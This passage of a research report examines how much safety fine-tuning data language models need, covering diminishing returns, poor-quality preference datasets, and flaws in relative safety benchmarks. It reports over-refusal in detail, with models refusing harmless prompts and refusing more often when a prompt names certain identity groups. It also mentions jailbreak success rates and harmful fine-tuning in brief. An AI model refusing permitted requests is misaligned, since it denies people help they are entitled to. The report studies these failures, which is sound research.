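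In that later training, Reflection first fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on a dataset that was 1.6% safety examples. It built these examples over several rounds by finding prompts that made the latest version either help with something harmful or refuse something harmless. It then used reinforcement learning, with safety tasks making up 5% of the mixture. Reflection left out tasks that the model already handled reliably, to focus training on the remaining failures.

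Reinforcement learning increased the rate at which the model refused or redirected harmful requests by 8.3%, but reduced its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. Merging the resulting model with the copy trained for general ability then lowered the rate of refusing or redirecting harmful requests by 4.4% and raised compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%. These are relative changes. If they compound, the two steps together raised the rate of refusing or redirecting harmful requests by about 3.5% and lowered harmless compliance by about 1.6%.

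The finished model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Working backwards, it must have refused about 86% of harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning, so the two later steps together added only about 3 points. This looks like diminishing returns, but the model already refused most harmful requests because of earlier fine-tuning, not because of curated pretraining data.

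Reflection reports no refusal rate for the base model, so readers can't calculate how much supervised fine-tuning contributed. It also doesn't compare Beam with a model pretrained without the filters. Training a second model of Beam's size would be extremely expensive, but the company already tests changes to its pretraining data on a series of much smaller models. It judges those changes mainly by how efficiently the models learn to predict text. Testing the same small models for safety before and after a fixed round of fine-tuning would give at least a rough measure of what each stage adds.

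## How quickly do returns fall as safety examples are added?

Returns usually fall fast. In several experiments, a few hundred to a thousand safety examples produced most of the improvement on direct harmful requests. Adding more can still prevent rarer failures, but it often makes a model refuse more harmless requests, and poorly made examples can make it less safe. These comparisons use the same starting model and change only the amount of safety data.

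### Llama 2's unfiltered data

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (*Llama 2*, 2023) left toxic text in the pretraining data for Llama 2, Meta's family of open-weight models, partly because they expected this to help the chat model generalise from fewer examples during safety tuning. They also wanted the base model to be useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and they worried that heavy filtering would accidentally remove text about some demographic groups.

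If Touvron and colleagues are right, filtering lowers the starting ASR but makes each later safety example less effective. They say they observed this in models trained on less heavily filtered data, but they don't present the comparison. The 4chan experiment by Li and colleagues fits this view, although it used general preference data instead of safety examples.

Llama 2's pretraining data wasn't very toxic. A classifier gave about 0.2% of the English documents a toxicity likelihood of 0.5 or more. Each document's score was the average of its lines' scores, so a long page with a few vile lines could score below 0.5. Still, 0.2% of 2 trillion tokens is about 4 billion, nearly twice the amount of 4chan text in Li and colleagues' best mixture. If the amount of toxic text matters more than its share, Llama 2's data contained plenty of it.

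### From no safety data to 100,000 examples

Touvron and colleagues also tested how much safety data their chat model needed. They kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. A safety reward model and a helpfulness reward model scored the answers of the six resulting models.

The mean safety score rose substantially as the researchers added safety data, and the worst-scoring answers gradually disappeared. Mean helpfulness stayed about the same, probably because the model already had so much helpfulness data. False refusals rose from 1 to 8 on roughly 16,000 ordinary prompts. On 210 borderline prompts, which sound dangerous but aren't, they rose from 15% to 27%, or about 25 more refusals.

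Two of the published examples show what happened to individual answers. One prompt asks for "hilariously spicy" jokes for a comedy roast. The other asks the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invites her out for a slice.

| Safety examples (approximate) | Roast: safety score | Roast: helpfulness score | Pizza: helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
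| 10,000 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| 25,000 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| 50,000 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 100,000 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

On the roast prompt, nearly all the safety gain came between 10,000 and 25,000 examples. On the pizza prompt, the model's answers were fine until the last step, when it declined the invitation and objected to the prompt calling pineapple an "abomination".

The safety score can rise when the model makes this sort of mistake. A third prompt is about the taste of "sex in a pan", a dessert. As the safety data increased, the model went from describing a dish to warning against sexual activity with a pan, and its safety score rose from 0.53 to 0.92. Some of the rise in the mean safety score could therefore come from over-refusal.

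### Why the average flattens first

The average safety score can rise only slightly even when the worst failures become much rarer. Suppose 95 answers out of 100 score 0.95 for safety and 5 score 0.05, for a mean of 0.905. If more training raises four of the five low scores to 0.95, the mean rises only to 0.941, but the number of unsafe answers falls by 80%.

Rare failures also take more data to fix, because a random sample of safety examples contains few that resemble them. Suppose a model learns to refuse a kind of harmful request as soon as it has seen one example. If kind $i$ makes up a share $q_i$ of both the training examples and the test, the expected ASR after $n$ examples is

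$$h(n)=\sum_i q_i\,(1-q_i)^n$$

The term $(1-q_i)^n$ is the chance that none of the $n$ examples is of kind $i$. Suppose ten common kinds each make up 9% of requests and a thousand rare kinds each make up 0.01%.

| Safety examples | Expected ASR | Gain from the previous row, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | |
| 100 | 9.9% | 90.1 |
| 1,000 | 9.0% | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.7% | 5.4 |
| 100,000 | Below 0.001% | 3.7 |

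The 9,000 examples after the first 1,000 remove more than half of the remaining failures, but a laboratory that stopped at 1,000 would think that more data was useless. Real models generalise from one kind of request to another, so the plateau here is exaggerated. The example also assumes random sampling. A laboratory that deliberately wrote one example of each kind of request would need only 1,010, which is a good reason to have a red team look for unusual failures.

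### When a few hundred examples are enough

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, reached a much lower figure than Meta's 100,000. They fine-tuned three base models (two sizes of the original LLaMA, and Falcon) on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. With no safety examples, the smaller LLaMA gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions the researchers checked by hand.

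Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. Scores on ordinary benchmarks hardly changed. But with 2,000 safety examples, the model gave over-cautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?"

Differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap between these figures. Bianchi and colleagues used direct requests and excluded deliberate attacks, whereas Meta's annotators wrote prompts with role play, false premises and misspellings. *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024) later got much worse results with the same recipe on another test. It compares the recipe with a method that learns from unsafe examples through a different loss.

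| Examples added | ASR, safe examples (Bianchi recipe) | ASR, unsafe examples (new method) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69.6% | 63.0% |
| 300 | 73.3% | 34.8% |
| 500 | 63.0% | 26.1% |
| 1,000 | 60.0% | 19.6% |

These percentages are consistent with a test of only about 46 prompts, so the rise at 300 examples could easily be chance. The gap between the columns is too large to be explained that way. Returns fell almost to zero under one method while results under the other were still improving, so a flat curve may reflect the limits of the training method rather than a lack of value in more data.

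The form of the examples matters too. Bianchi and colleagues found that training on questions, such as how to break into a house, gave less protection than training on instructions, such as a request to write a guide to breaking in.

### Is over-refusal caused by too much safety data?

The problem may be that the safety data lacks harmless requests that look harmful. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) notes that Bianchi and colleagues' data had none. A model trained without such requests has little basis for distinguishing shooting a photo from shooting a person.

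Adding a few harmless examples to the safety data greatly reduces over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, on 1,000 safety examples. Without harmless examples, over-refusal reached as much as 54.7%. Adding 100 harmless requests with helpful answers cut it to 6.7–12%, but the attack success rate (ASR) rose slightly, from 1.3–2.0% to 4.0–7.3%.

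*STAR-1* (2025) reports a smaller improvement. When up to 915 harmless variants were added to a set of 1,000 safety examples, the share of borderline requests that the models did not wrongly refuse rose from 68.9% to 78.1%.

The wording of the safe answers also affects false refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared answers that only refuse, answers that only explain what is wrong with the request, and answers that do both. Models trained on the explanation-only answers had the fewest false refusals at every safety dataset size, from 256 to 2,048 examples.

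Model size also changes the balance. When Meta tested different data mixtures for Llama 3 in 2024, its 8-billion-parameter models needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter ones to become comparably safe. The larger models were also better at telling harmful requests from borderline ones. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) likewise found fewer false refusals in larger models of the same family after training them to reflect on safety before refusing. The number of safety examples that suffices for a small experimental model may therefore be more than a large one needs, or too few if the large model faces harder attacks.

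### Ten examples, or just one

Some recent experiments needed hardly any safety data. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* that 10 examples were enough to make a reasoning model refuse effectively. In *Safety at One Shot* (2026), Zhang, He and colleagues needed only one. They first fine-tuned a chat version of Llama 3.1 on 100 harmful examples, which raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 95.5%. Ten passes over a single refusal then lowered it to 0%.

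They explain this by looking at gradients, the changes to the model's weights that each training example calls for. They broke each gradient into separate directions and measured the share of its total strength in the largest $k$:

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i}\sigma_i^2}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the strength of direction $i$. In Llama 3.1, the top 20 directions accounted for 92%. The directions for one general refusal also overlapped heavily with those for the average of 256 safety examples. After the first example, then, most others push the model roughly the same way. Zhang and colleagues report that adding more brought diminishing returns in safety and noticeably worse performance on the model's main task.

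This is a good explanation of why returns can fall so quickly, but these models had already been through safety training. One example may be enough to restore safe behavior a model has already learned, but far too few to teach it. Xie and colleagues similarly think their 10 examples mainly activate knowledge the model already has. The single example also had to be chosen carefully. In another test, general refusals lowered the ASR to nearly zero, but a refusal about malware left it at 16.4%.

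More safety examples still helped reasoning models resist attacks. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* compared 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples and found that 1,000 gave a much lower attack success rate than 100, with slightly more over-refusal. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), which studied models that use only some of their parameters for each word, found that 25% to 50% of its attack examples usually worked about as well as all of them.

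Researchers disagree about whether additional safety data makes a reasoning model worse at reasoning. Xie and colleagues found that reasoning ability declined as they added ordinary safety data. On one dataset, safety training raised the average safety score from 38.3% to 99.5% but cut reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. In their 2025 comparison, Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning stayed stable at every amount of safety data they tested.

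The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may explain the conflict. Xie and colleagues used a rate ten times the one that worked best in the other experiment, where higher rates also damaged reasoning. Another possible explanation is that their safety data came from other models. When they had the model rewrite that data in its own words before training, its reasoning accuracy recovered to 48.7% and its safety score was 96.3%.

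Their results also show that a safety curve can easily seem to have reached its limit. Two models given ordinary training on different datasets had the same average safety score, 98.4%. On BeaverTails, a separate set of harmful prompts, one gave harmful answers 17.1% of the time and the other 40.0%.

### When more safety data makes a model less safe

Safety data can make results worse, not just stop improving them. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on seven ordinary tasks, including mathematics and translation. They mixed in one safety example for every hundred task examples, chosen either at random or with their own selection method. The safety examples came from two public datasets, Aegis and the training data of BeaverTails.

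| Chat model | ASR, no safety data | BeaverTails, random | BeaverTails, selected | Aegis, random | Aegis, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.2% | 59.2% | 13.7% | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.1% | 50.1% | 12.3% | 13.8% | 4.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 88.3% | 62.4% | 37.8% | 30.0% |

Random examples from BeaverTails made all three models less safe. Some of its "safe" answers aren't safe. For instance, one answers a question about slipping an insect into someone's food by starting to discuss how to get a friend to eat something new. Llama 3 already refused that request, so training on the example would teach it to behave worse.

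The selection method looks for examples that would correct the model. The researchers averaged the model's internal activity over 100 refusals and over 100 harmful answers. They then gave any answer a refusal score, $R$, which is higher when the activity it produces is closer to the first average than to the second. The value of a safety example is

$$R(x,y_{\text{safe}})-R(x,y_{\text{own}})$$

where $x$ is the harmful request, $y_{\text{safe}}$ is the dataset's answer and $y_{\text{own}}$ is the answer the model gives before training. A refusal is worth most where the model would have complied. The insect example scored −0.27, and a refusal to help deface Mount Rushmore, which the model had partly answered, scored 0.24.

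Much of the improvement came from simply discarding bad answers. Another method kept only refusals and balanced them across types of harm, which lowered Llama 3's ASR with BeaverTails from 59.2% to 27.9%. But that was still above the 20.2% it had with no safety data, so the choice among refusals mattered as well. (The size of the benefit is a little uncertain, because a later table in *DataRx* gives 17.2% instead of 13.7% for the selected examples.)

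Zhang and colleagues isolated this effect in a simpler experiment. They divided harmful prompts into those a model already refused and those it answered unsafely, then paired them all with the same one-sentence refusal. In all three models, training on the prompts answered unsafely gave a lower ASR than training on those already refused. This is perhaps the clearest evidence that returns diminish because a model learns little from examples it already gets right.

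Curation could likewise reduce the gain from adding safety examples, because fewer examples in any given safety dataset would be useful. A laboratory could compensate by choosing examples from cases where the model pretrained on curated data still fails.

The researchers also varied the amount of safety data during mathematics training. Adding more BeaverTails data made the models less safe. A small amount of Aegis data lowered the ASR sharply, but adding more sometimes raised it again, perhaps because the models overfitted to a narrow range of harms. Safer models generally over-refused more. Meta had similarly concluded that the quality of safety data mattered more than its quantity for Llama 3.

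### The experiment nobody has reported

None of these experiments varies the pretraining data and the amount of safety data together. Bianchi and colleagues used different base models, but those differed in much more than how their pretraining data was curated. Meta varied the amount of safety data for Llama 2 without pretraining a filtered version, so its expectation that an unfiltered model would need fewer examples remains untested.

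A suitable grid would have one row for each base model. A reasonable start would be four models of the same size, pretrained on the same amount of text: one on ordinary text, one with harmful text removed, one with that text rewritten, and one with refusals added. The columns would be 0, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 safety examples, added to the same general fine-tuning data. Each set should contain all the smaller ones, so that only the number of safety examples changes along a row.

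With three fine-tuning runs per cell, the grid would need 84 fine-tuning runs but only four pretraining runs, one per row. Tice and colleagues spent about $35,000 on each of their models, so at that price the four pretraining runs would cost about $140,000. A second pretraining run for each row would double that cost and show how much the results vary by chance.

Fine-tuning has to start from base models. *FalseReject* (2025) did this to keep earlier safety training from confounding its results, and included a comparison with models trained only on general data. The general data also needs checking, since Bianchi and colleagues point out that models trained on conversations with ChatGPT pick up some of its refusals. The safety sets should include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in a fixed proportion, perhaps one for every ten harmful requests. Otherwise the larger sets would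 cause over-refusal that could have been avoided.

Each cell needs separate scores for direct requests, attacks, and harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, plus another attack success rate (ASR) measured after benign fine-tuning. Measuring rare failures takes more than 1,000 prompts. With 1,000, the difference between true ASRs of 1% and 0.5% is only slightly larger than its standard error of 0.4 points.

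A simple curve for each row would then separate the possible effects of curation:

$$h(n)=h_\infty+\frac{h_0-h_\infty}{1+n/m}$$

Here $h_0$ is the ASR with no safety examples, $h_\infty$ is the floor it approaches as more of this data is added, and $m$ is the number of examples needed to get halfway from $h_0$ to $h_\infty$. Curation should lower $h_0$. Meta's argument implies that filtering also raises $m$.

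For example, suppose an unfiltered model starts at 40% and has an $m$ of 100, while a filtered one starts at 10% and has an $m$ of 800, and both could eventually reach zero. After 100 safety examples, the filtered model is safer, at 8.9% against 20%. The two are equally safe after 600 examples, and after 3,000 the unfiltered model is safer, at 1.3% against 2.1%. A laboratory that tested the models after only one amount of safety training could therefore conclude that filtering helps or that it does harm, depending on the amount.

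## What do harmlessness datasets and relative grades fail to show?

A harmlessness dataset records which of two answers people found less harmful, and a relative grade compares one model's score with another's. Neither shows how often a model gives harmful answers, so neither can show on its own how much fine-tuning improved a clean base model. In the best-known dataset, many of the preferred answers are still harmful. On a leading industry benchmark, a model's grade can fall because another model improved.

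### Choosing the less harmful answer

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Anthropic released these choices as the Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset of about 160,000 examples.

Crowdworkers produced the two parts of the dataset separately. For the helpful part, they asked a model for advice or assistance and picked the more helpful of two answers. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful one, so the other became the preferred answer. The researchers gave them no definition of harm because they wanted varied examples. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026), which still uses the dataset for training, notes that picking the more harmful answer also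 steered the conversations towards harm.

A label in the harmless part therefore ranks two answers and doesn't certify either as safe. A reward model usually learns from such pairs by predicting people's choices from the difference between two scores:

$$P(y^+\text{ preferred to }y^-)=\sigma\big(R(y^+)-R(y^-)\big)$$

Scores of 1 and 0 give the same prediction as scores of −8 and −9 because only the difference between them matters, so no score marks the line between safe and unsafe answers. DPO has the same limitation because its loss also depends only on a difference between the two answers.

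Ranked pairs can still make a model safer. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues report that a model trained on both parts of the data was significantly more harmless than one trained only on the helpful part.

### An audit of the preferred answers

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) checked how good the preferred answers were. They read 400 conversations from the harmless part of the dataset to develop categories, then graded a random tenth of that part's 42,000 conversations.

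Only 11.8% of the responses that crowdworkers preferred were acceptable, in that the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed, for example by repeating the question or producing a string of punctuation. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and crowdworkers preferred them because the alternative was worse.

These shares are approximate. The researchers graded the conversations themselves, with one person per conversation, and accepted the crowdworkers' sometimes odd idea of a harmful request. One prompt asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. An ordinary reply may have counted as harmful, because an acceptable answer had to refuse or warn.

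Even so, this is a serious problem for anyone using the dataset to compare base models. A model that learned to imitate the preferred answers perfectly through supervised fine-tuning would give harmful answers to about 44% of such prompts, whatever it did before. A base model that started at 80% would improve by 36 points, and one that started at 10% would get 34 points worse. The quality of the examples would cause this difference, but it would look like an extreme case of diminishing returns. A DPO step afterwards might repair some of the damage.

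### Refusals and who gets them

Chehbouni and colleagues also trained three older models, chosen because they had no extensive safety training. Each model went through supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers and then DPO. One version of each model learned from only the helpful part of the dataset, another from the full dataset, and a third from a filtered dataset that excluded every conversation whose prompt mentioned one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They then measured refusals on XSTest.

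| Model | Training data | Refused unsafe prompts | Refused safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpful part | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| | Full | 61.2% | 33.7% |
| | Filtered | 49.2% | 23.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful part | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| | Full | 44.2% | 16.0% |
| | Filtered | 39.3% | 17.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful part | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| | Full | 62.5% | 26.0% |
| | Filtered | 59.3% | 21.4% |

The models clearly learned to refuse from the harmless part, but they also learned some incompetence. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's answers after training on the full dataset, and the models often apologised for not understanding. The test counted phrases such as "I'm sorry" as refusals, so some of those apologies probably raised the safety score.

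Over-refusal also depended heavily on whom a prompt mentioned. The researchers took 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination and rewrote each for all 50 identity terms. On the safe prompts, GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of those about African Americans and 88% about Hispanic people, but 30% about young people and 20% about older people. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmless part of the dataset, while "old" and "young" are more common in the helpful part. The models may have learned to treat some groups' names as signs of danger.

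Training on the filtered data reduced over-refusal for almost every group, which supports this explanation. But it also made GPT-2 refuse less in general. On the standard XSTest prompts, its odds of refusing fell by about 40% for both safe and unsafe prompts, so some of the improvement may have come from training on fewer refusals.

Chehbouni and colleagues then surveyed 100 papers that cite the original work, selected by Google Scholar's relevance ranking. Fewer than half were about safety, and most used the dataset as a general test of preference learning or cited the work as background. Half mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, often as an unavoidable consequence of making models safe. Chehbouni and colleagues blame much of this trade-off on poor data and oversimplified goals. They have a good case, since other researchers have cut over-refusal sharply by adding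 a few harmless requests to the safety data.

### Labelling safety separately

A dataset can also record whether each answer is safe. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, collected 265,000 question-and-answer pairs from 44,600 prompts. Each pair has its own safety label, and the labels cover 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. The dataset also has 166,800 preferences between answers, some given separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) describes a version with 83,400 preferences, which 28 people labelled with help from GPT-4.

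With PKU-SafeRLHF's labels, a developer can tell whether both answers in a pair are safe, both are harmful, or only one is safe. HH gives the same kind of label in all three cases. A developer using PKU-SafeRLHF can therefore drop every pair whose preferred answer is harmful before fine-tuning, and give severe harms more weight than mild ones.

All the answers in PKU-SafeRLHF came from Llama-family models, so they may not include the mistakes that a model pretrained on curated data would make. Each prompt appears with about six answers on average, so a random split could put the same prompt in both the training data and the test data. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls it essential to remove repeated prompts.

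### Test prompts that resemble the training data

A test can make a model look better than it is even if none of the test prompts appeared in training. *SAFER-INSTRUCT* (Shi, Chen and Zhao, 2023) compared versions of Alpaca, an early open chat model with 7 billion parameters, that were trained on different safety datasets. Each version answered 300 prompts from each of three sources, and GPT-4 judged whether the answers were safe.

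| Model | Safe on HH prompts | Safe on BeaverTails prompts | Safe on Safer-Instruct prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 48.0% | 53.0% | 17.7% |
| Trained on BeaverTails | 96.3% | 87.7% | 25.7% |
| Trained on HH | 86.0% | 81.7% | 47.7% |
| Trained on Safer-Instruct | 94.7% | 93.7% | 96.7% |

The model trained on BeaverTails had less than 4 points left to gain on HH prompts but 74 points on Safer-Instruct prompts. BeaverTails took its training prompts from another Anthropic red-teaming collection, so the HH test prompts resembled those the model had trained on. Someone who used only the HH test would conclude that further safety training was nearly pointless. Whether this model looks safer than the one trained on HH also depends on the test.

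Shi and colleagues' own model also gained most on the kind of prompt it was trained on, although it did well on all three kinds. Its training data gave the same stock refusal as the preferred answer to every harmful request and included an equal number of ordinary requests. On MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness in conversation, it scored 4.63 out of 10, compared with 4.43 for the original Alpaca and 3.03 for the model trained on HH. Shi and colleagues think HH encourages excessive caution and follow-up questions, which GPT-4, the judge, tends to mark down.

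A comparison of base models can mislead if the curated pretraining text resembles the test. The curated model would then start with a low score and gain little from fine-tuning, but both results could disappear with prompts from another source.

### When almost every comparison is a tie

Recent chat models already score so well on many safety tests that training on HH hardly changes their scores. *SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used DPO to train seven released models on 6,000 HH pairs as a baseline for its own method. It then used another model, Gemma 4 31B, to compare each tuned model's answers with the original model's.

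| Model | Tuned answer less harmful | Original less harmful | Tie | More helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.8% | 0.0% | 98.2% | Tuned |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5% | 0.2% | 98.3% | Tuned |
| Mistral 7B | 2.5% | 3.1% | 94.4% | No clear difference |
| Mistral 24B | 3.0% | 0.5% | 96.4% | No clear difference |
| Phi-4 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 99.0% | Original |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.6% | 0.0% | 99.4% | No clear difference |
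| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 99.7% | Original |

Wins and losses on harmlessness were each at most 3.1%, so almost all comparisons were ties, and the win rate depends on how ties are counted. Llama 3.1 8B's is about 51% if ties count as half a win and 100% if they are excluded. The training did change the models somewhat. The judge found a significant difference in helpfulness for four of them, with the two Llama models becoming more helpful and Phi-4 and the larger Qwen model becoming less helpful.

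Training on HH can make a model safer. It raised GPT-2's refusals of unsafe prompts from almost zero to 61%. Manoranjan and colleagues started from models that already had safety training, and used a small sample of the data, a very low learning rate and a single pass. Their result is a good example of a test with little room for improvement, but it isn't evidence about curated pretraining.

A tie can also mean either that both answers are safe or that both are harmful. Manoranjan and colleagues warn that a high rate of ties doesn't certify safety, and they ran absolute tests on the models trained with their own method. Their version of Mistral 7B tied with the original on 95.7% of harmlessness comparisons. A separate classifier rated 96.2% of its answers safe, so most of those ties were probably between two safe answers. But the pairwise test didn't include enough hard requests to expose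 the model's weaknesses. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the same model had an attack success rate of 38.8%.

The judge may also have missed some differences. On a sample of 50 comparisons, it agreed with the majority of three human graders about harmlessness only 81.6% of the time. If it called nearly all of those comparisons ties, as it did elsewhere, people must have seen a difference in many of those ties. Two other AI judges agreed with it 94% to 99% of the time, which suggests that AI judges may miss the same differences.

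### Grades that depend on another system

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry nonprofit MLCommons, turns a system's score into one of five grades. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe how it works. The system answers prompts in 12 categories of hazard, and a group of AI judges decides which answers violate the benchmark's rules. MLCommons divides the system's violation rate by the rate of a reference system:

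$$S^*=\frac{S_{\text{system}}}{S_{\text{reference}}}$$

This ratio determines every grade except the highest. The last two columns show what the rules mean for two possible reference rates.

| Grade | Rule | Violation rate, if the reference is 2% | Violation rate, if the reference is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Violation rate of at most 0.1% | Up to 0.1% | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | Ratio of at most 0.5 | Up to 1% | Up to 0.5% |
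| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 | 1% to 3% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Fair | Ratio from 1.5 to below 3 | 3% to 6% | 1.5% to 3% |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more | 6% or more | 3% or more |

With a 2% reference, a system that violates the rules 0.9% of the time is graded Very Good, and one at 1.1% is graded Good. With a 1% reference, the system at 0.9% is graded only Good, although its answers haven't changed.

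A single new model can easily change the reference. MLCommons looks at "accessible" systems, which have fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly open weights. It takes the two with the lowest violation rates and uses the higher of those rates as the reference. If the rates are 1% and 2%, the reference is 2%. If someone then releases a small open model with a rate of 0.8%, the two lowest rates become 0.8% and 1%, and the reference drops to 1%. Better data curation at one laboratory could therefore lower the grades of models at several others.

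Grades are also a poor measure of what fine-tuning gained. With the reference at 2%, fine-tuning that lowers one model's rate from 2.9% to 1.1% leaves its grade at Good. Fine-tuning that lowers a cleaner model's rate from 1.1% to 0.9% raises its grade to Very Good. Only the cleaner model's grade improves, even though the other model's rate falls by nine times as many percentage points.

The benchmark doesn't measure over-refusal, and it uses only single prompts. It also doesn't test expert attackers, who would succeed more often than its scores imply. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval raised the effectiveness of its attack prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of adjustment. The benchmark's 12 categories don't include deception or power-seeking by an AI system, so a grade can't show whether Tice and colleagues' alignment documents worked.

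MLCommons takes sensible precautions against training to the test. It keeps some prompts and the details of its judges secret, and it can ban developers who tune a system to selectively refuse the tested topics.

MLCommons also has a benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, use the same five grades. Their reference is the accessible system with the second-lowest violation rate on harmful prompts without a jailbreak. They use the same reference for jailbreak prompts so that the two grades are comparable. Accessible systems now include models of up to about 31 billion parameters, but they tested only three. The reference is therefore the middle one of three, and adding or dropping one model could change it.

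### Too few failures to count

Small violation rates are hard to measure precisely. If a model gives 5 violating answers to 1,000 prompts, its measured rate is 0.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2% to 1.2%. Against a reference known to be exactly 1%, the ratio could be from 0.2 to 1.2, which covers most of the Very Good grade and much of Good. If the reference's 1% is itself an estimate from 10 violations in 1,000 prompts, the interval for the ratio widens to about 0.2 to 1.5.

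The absolute threshold for Excellent has this problem too. On a test of 1,000 prompts, it allows one violation. A system with a true violation rate of 0.3%, three times the limit, would still pass about one time in five, while one exactly at the 0.1% limit would fail about one time in four.

Results for individual hazards are even less certain. The jailbreak benchmark uses 24 original prompts per hazard, so a single violation on the unmodified prompts gives a system a violation rate of 4.2%. A system with a true rate of 10% has an 8% chance of producing no violations across all 24. Maple and colleagues identify this as the smallest sample in their design and plan to enlarge it.

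Sampling error also makes it harder to detect a gain on a clean model. Suppose fine-tuning halves the rate of harmful answers, and a laboratory wants an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. If the rate falls from 40% to 20%, the laboratory needs about 80 prompts before fine-tuning and another 80 after. If the rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, the laboratory needs about 4,700 each time. Using the same prompts both times would usually reduce these numbers. With 1,000 prompts per test, the laboratory would almost certainly detect the first gain but probably miss the second, and it might then report that fine-tuning does nothing for clean models.

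### Mistakes by the judge

Larger samples don't correct a judge that makes systematic errors. Let $h$ be the true share of harmful answers, $a$ the share of harmful answers that the judge passes as safe, and $b$ the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

$$m=(1-a)\,h+b\,(1-h)$$

A relative score changes little when the judge misses harmful answers. If the judge misses a fifth of them for every system and flags no harmless ones, every measured rate falls by a fifth and the ratios stay the same.

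False alarms are worse, because they add nearly the same amount to every rate. Suppose a judge catches every unsafe answer but also flags 1% of safe ones. If the true rates of unsafe answers are 0.8% for a system and 2% for the reference, the measured rates are about 1.8% and 3.0%. The ratio rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and the grade falls from Very Good to Good. Even a system that gave no unsafe answers would almost certainly not be graded Excellent.

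This kind of error can also make returns appear to diminish. With the same judge, a true fall in the rate of harmful answers from 40% to 20% appears as a 49% reduction, while a true fall from 1% to 0.5% appears as only a 25% reduction, although fine-tuning halved the rate in both cases.

Ghosh and colleagues designed AILuminate's judges to miss as little harm as possible and accepted a high rate of false alarms. They consider judge error the benchmark's largest source of uncertainty and say that a system's error band can span several grades. They also argue that measuring the reference with the same judges substantially reduces the effect of this error on grades, which is right for missed violations but only partly right for false alarms.

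When Maple and colleagues checked the jailbreak benchmark's judges against human labels, the judges had passed 16.4% of harmful answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Those error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, so readers can't use them to correct the published scores. If they did apply, the judges would flag 37.9% of answers even when every answer was safe, but the reported averages were 11.1% without jailbreaks and 18.7% with them. Perhaps the 859 answers with human labels were unusually difficult.

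Maple and colleagues acknowledge that judge error may vary with the length and format of an answer, and a relative grade can't correct for that variation. This could easily matter for curated models. A model that has learned to respond to harmful questions with history lessons writes very different answers from one that gives short refusals, and a judge may grade one kind more accurately than the other.

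Changing the judge can reverse a ranking. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4 rated the model trained on HH safer on average than the one trained on BeaverTails (71.8% to 69.9%), but Claude 3 rated the BeaverTails model safer (67.1% to 65.9%).

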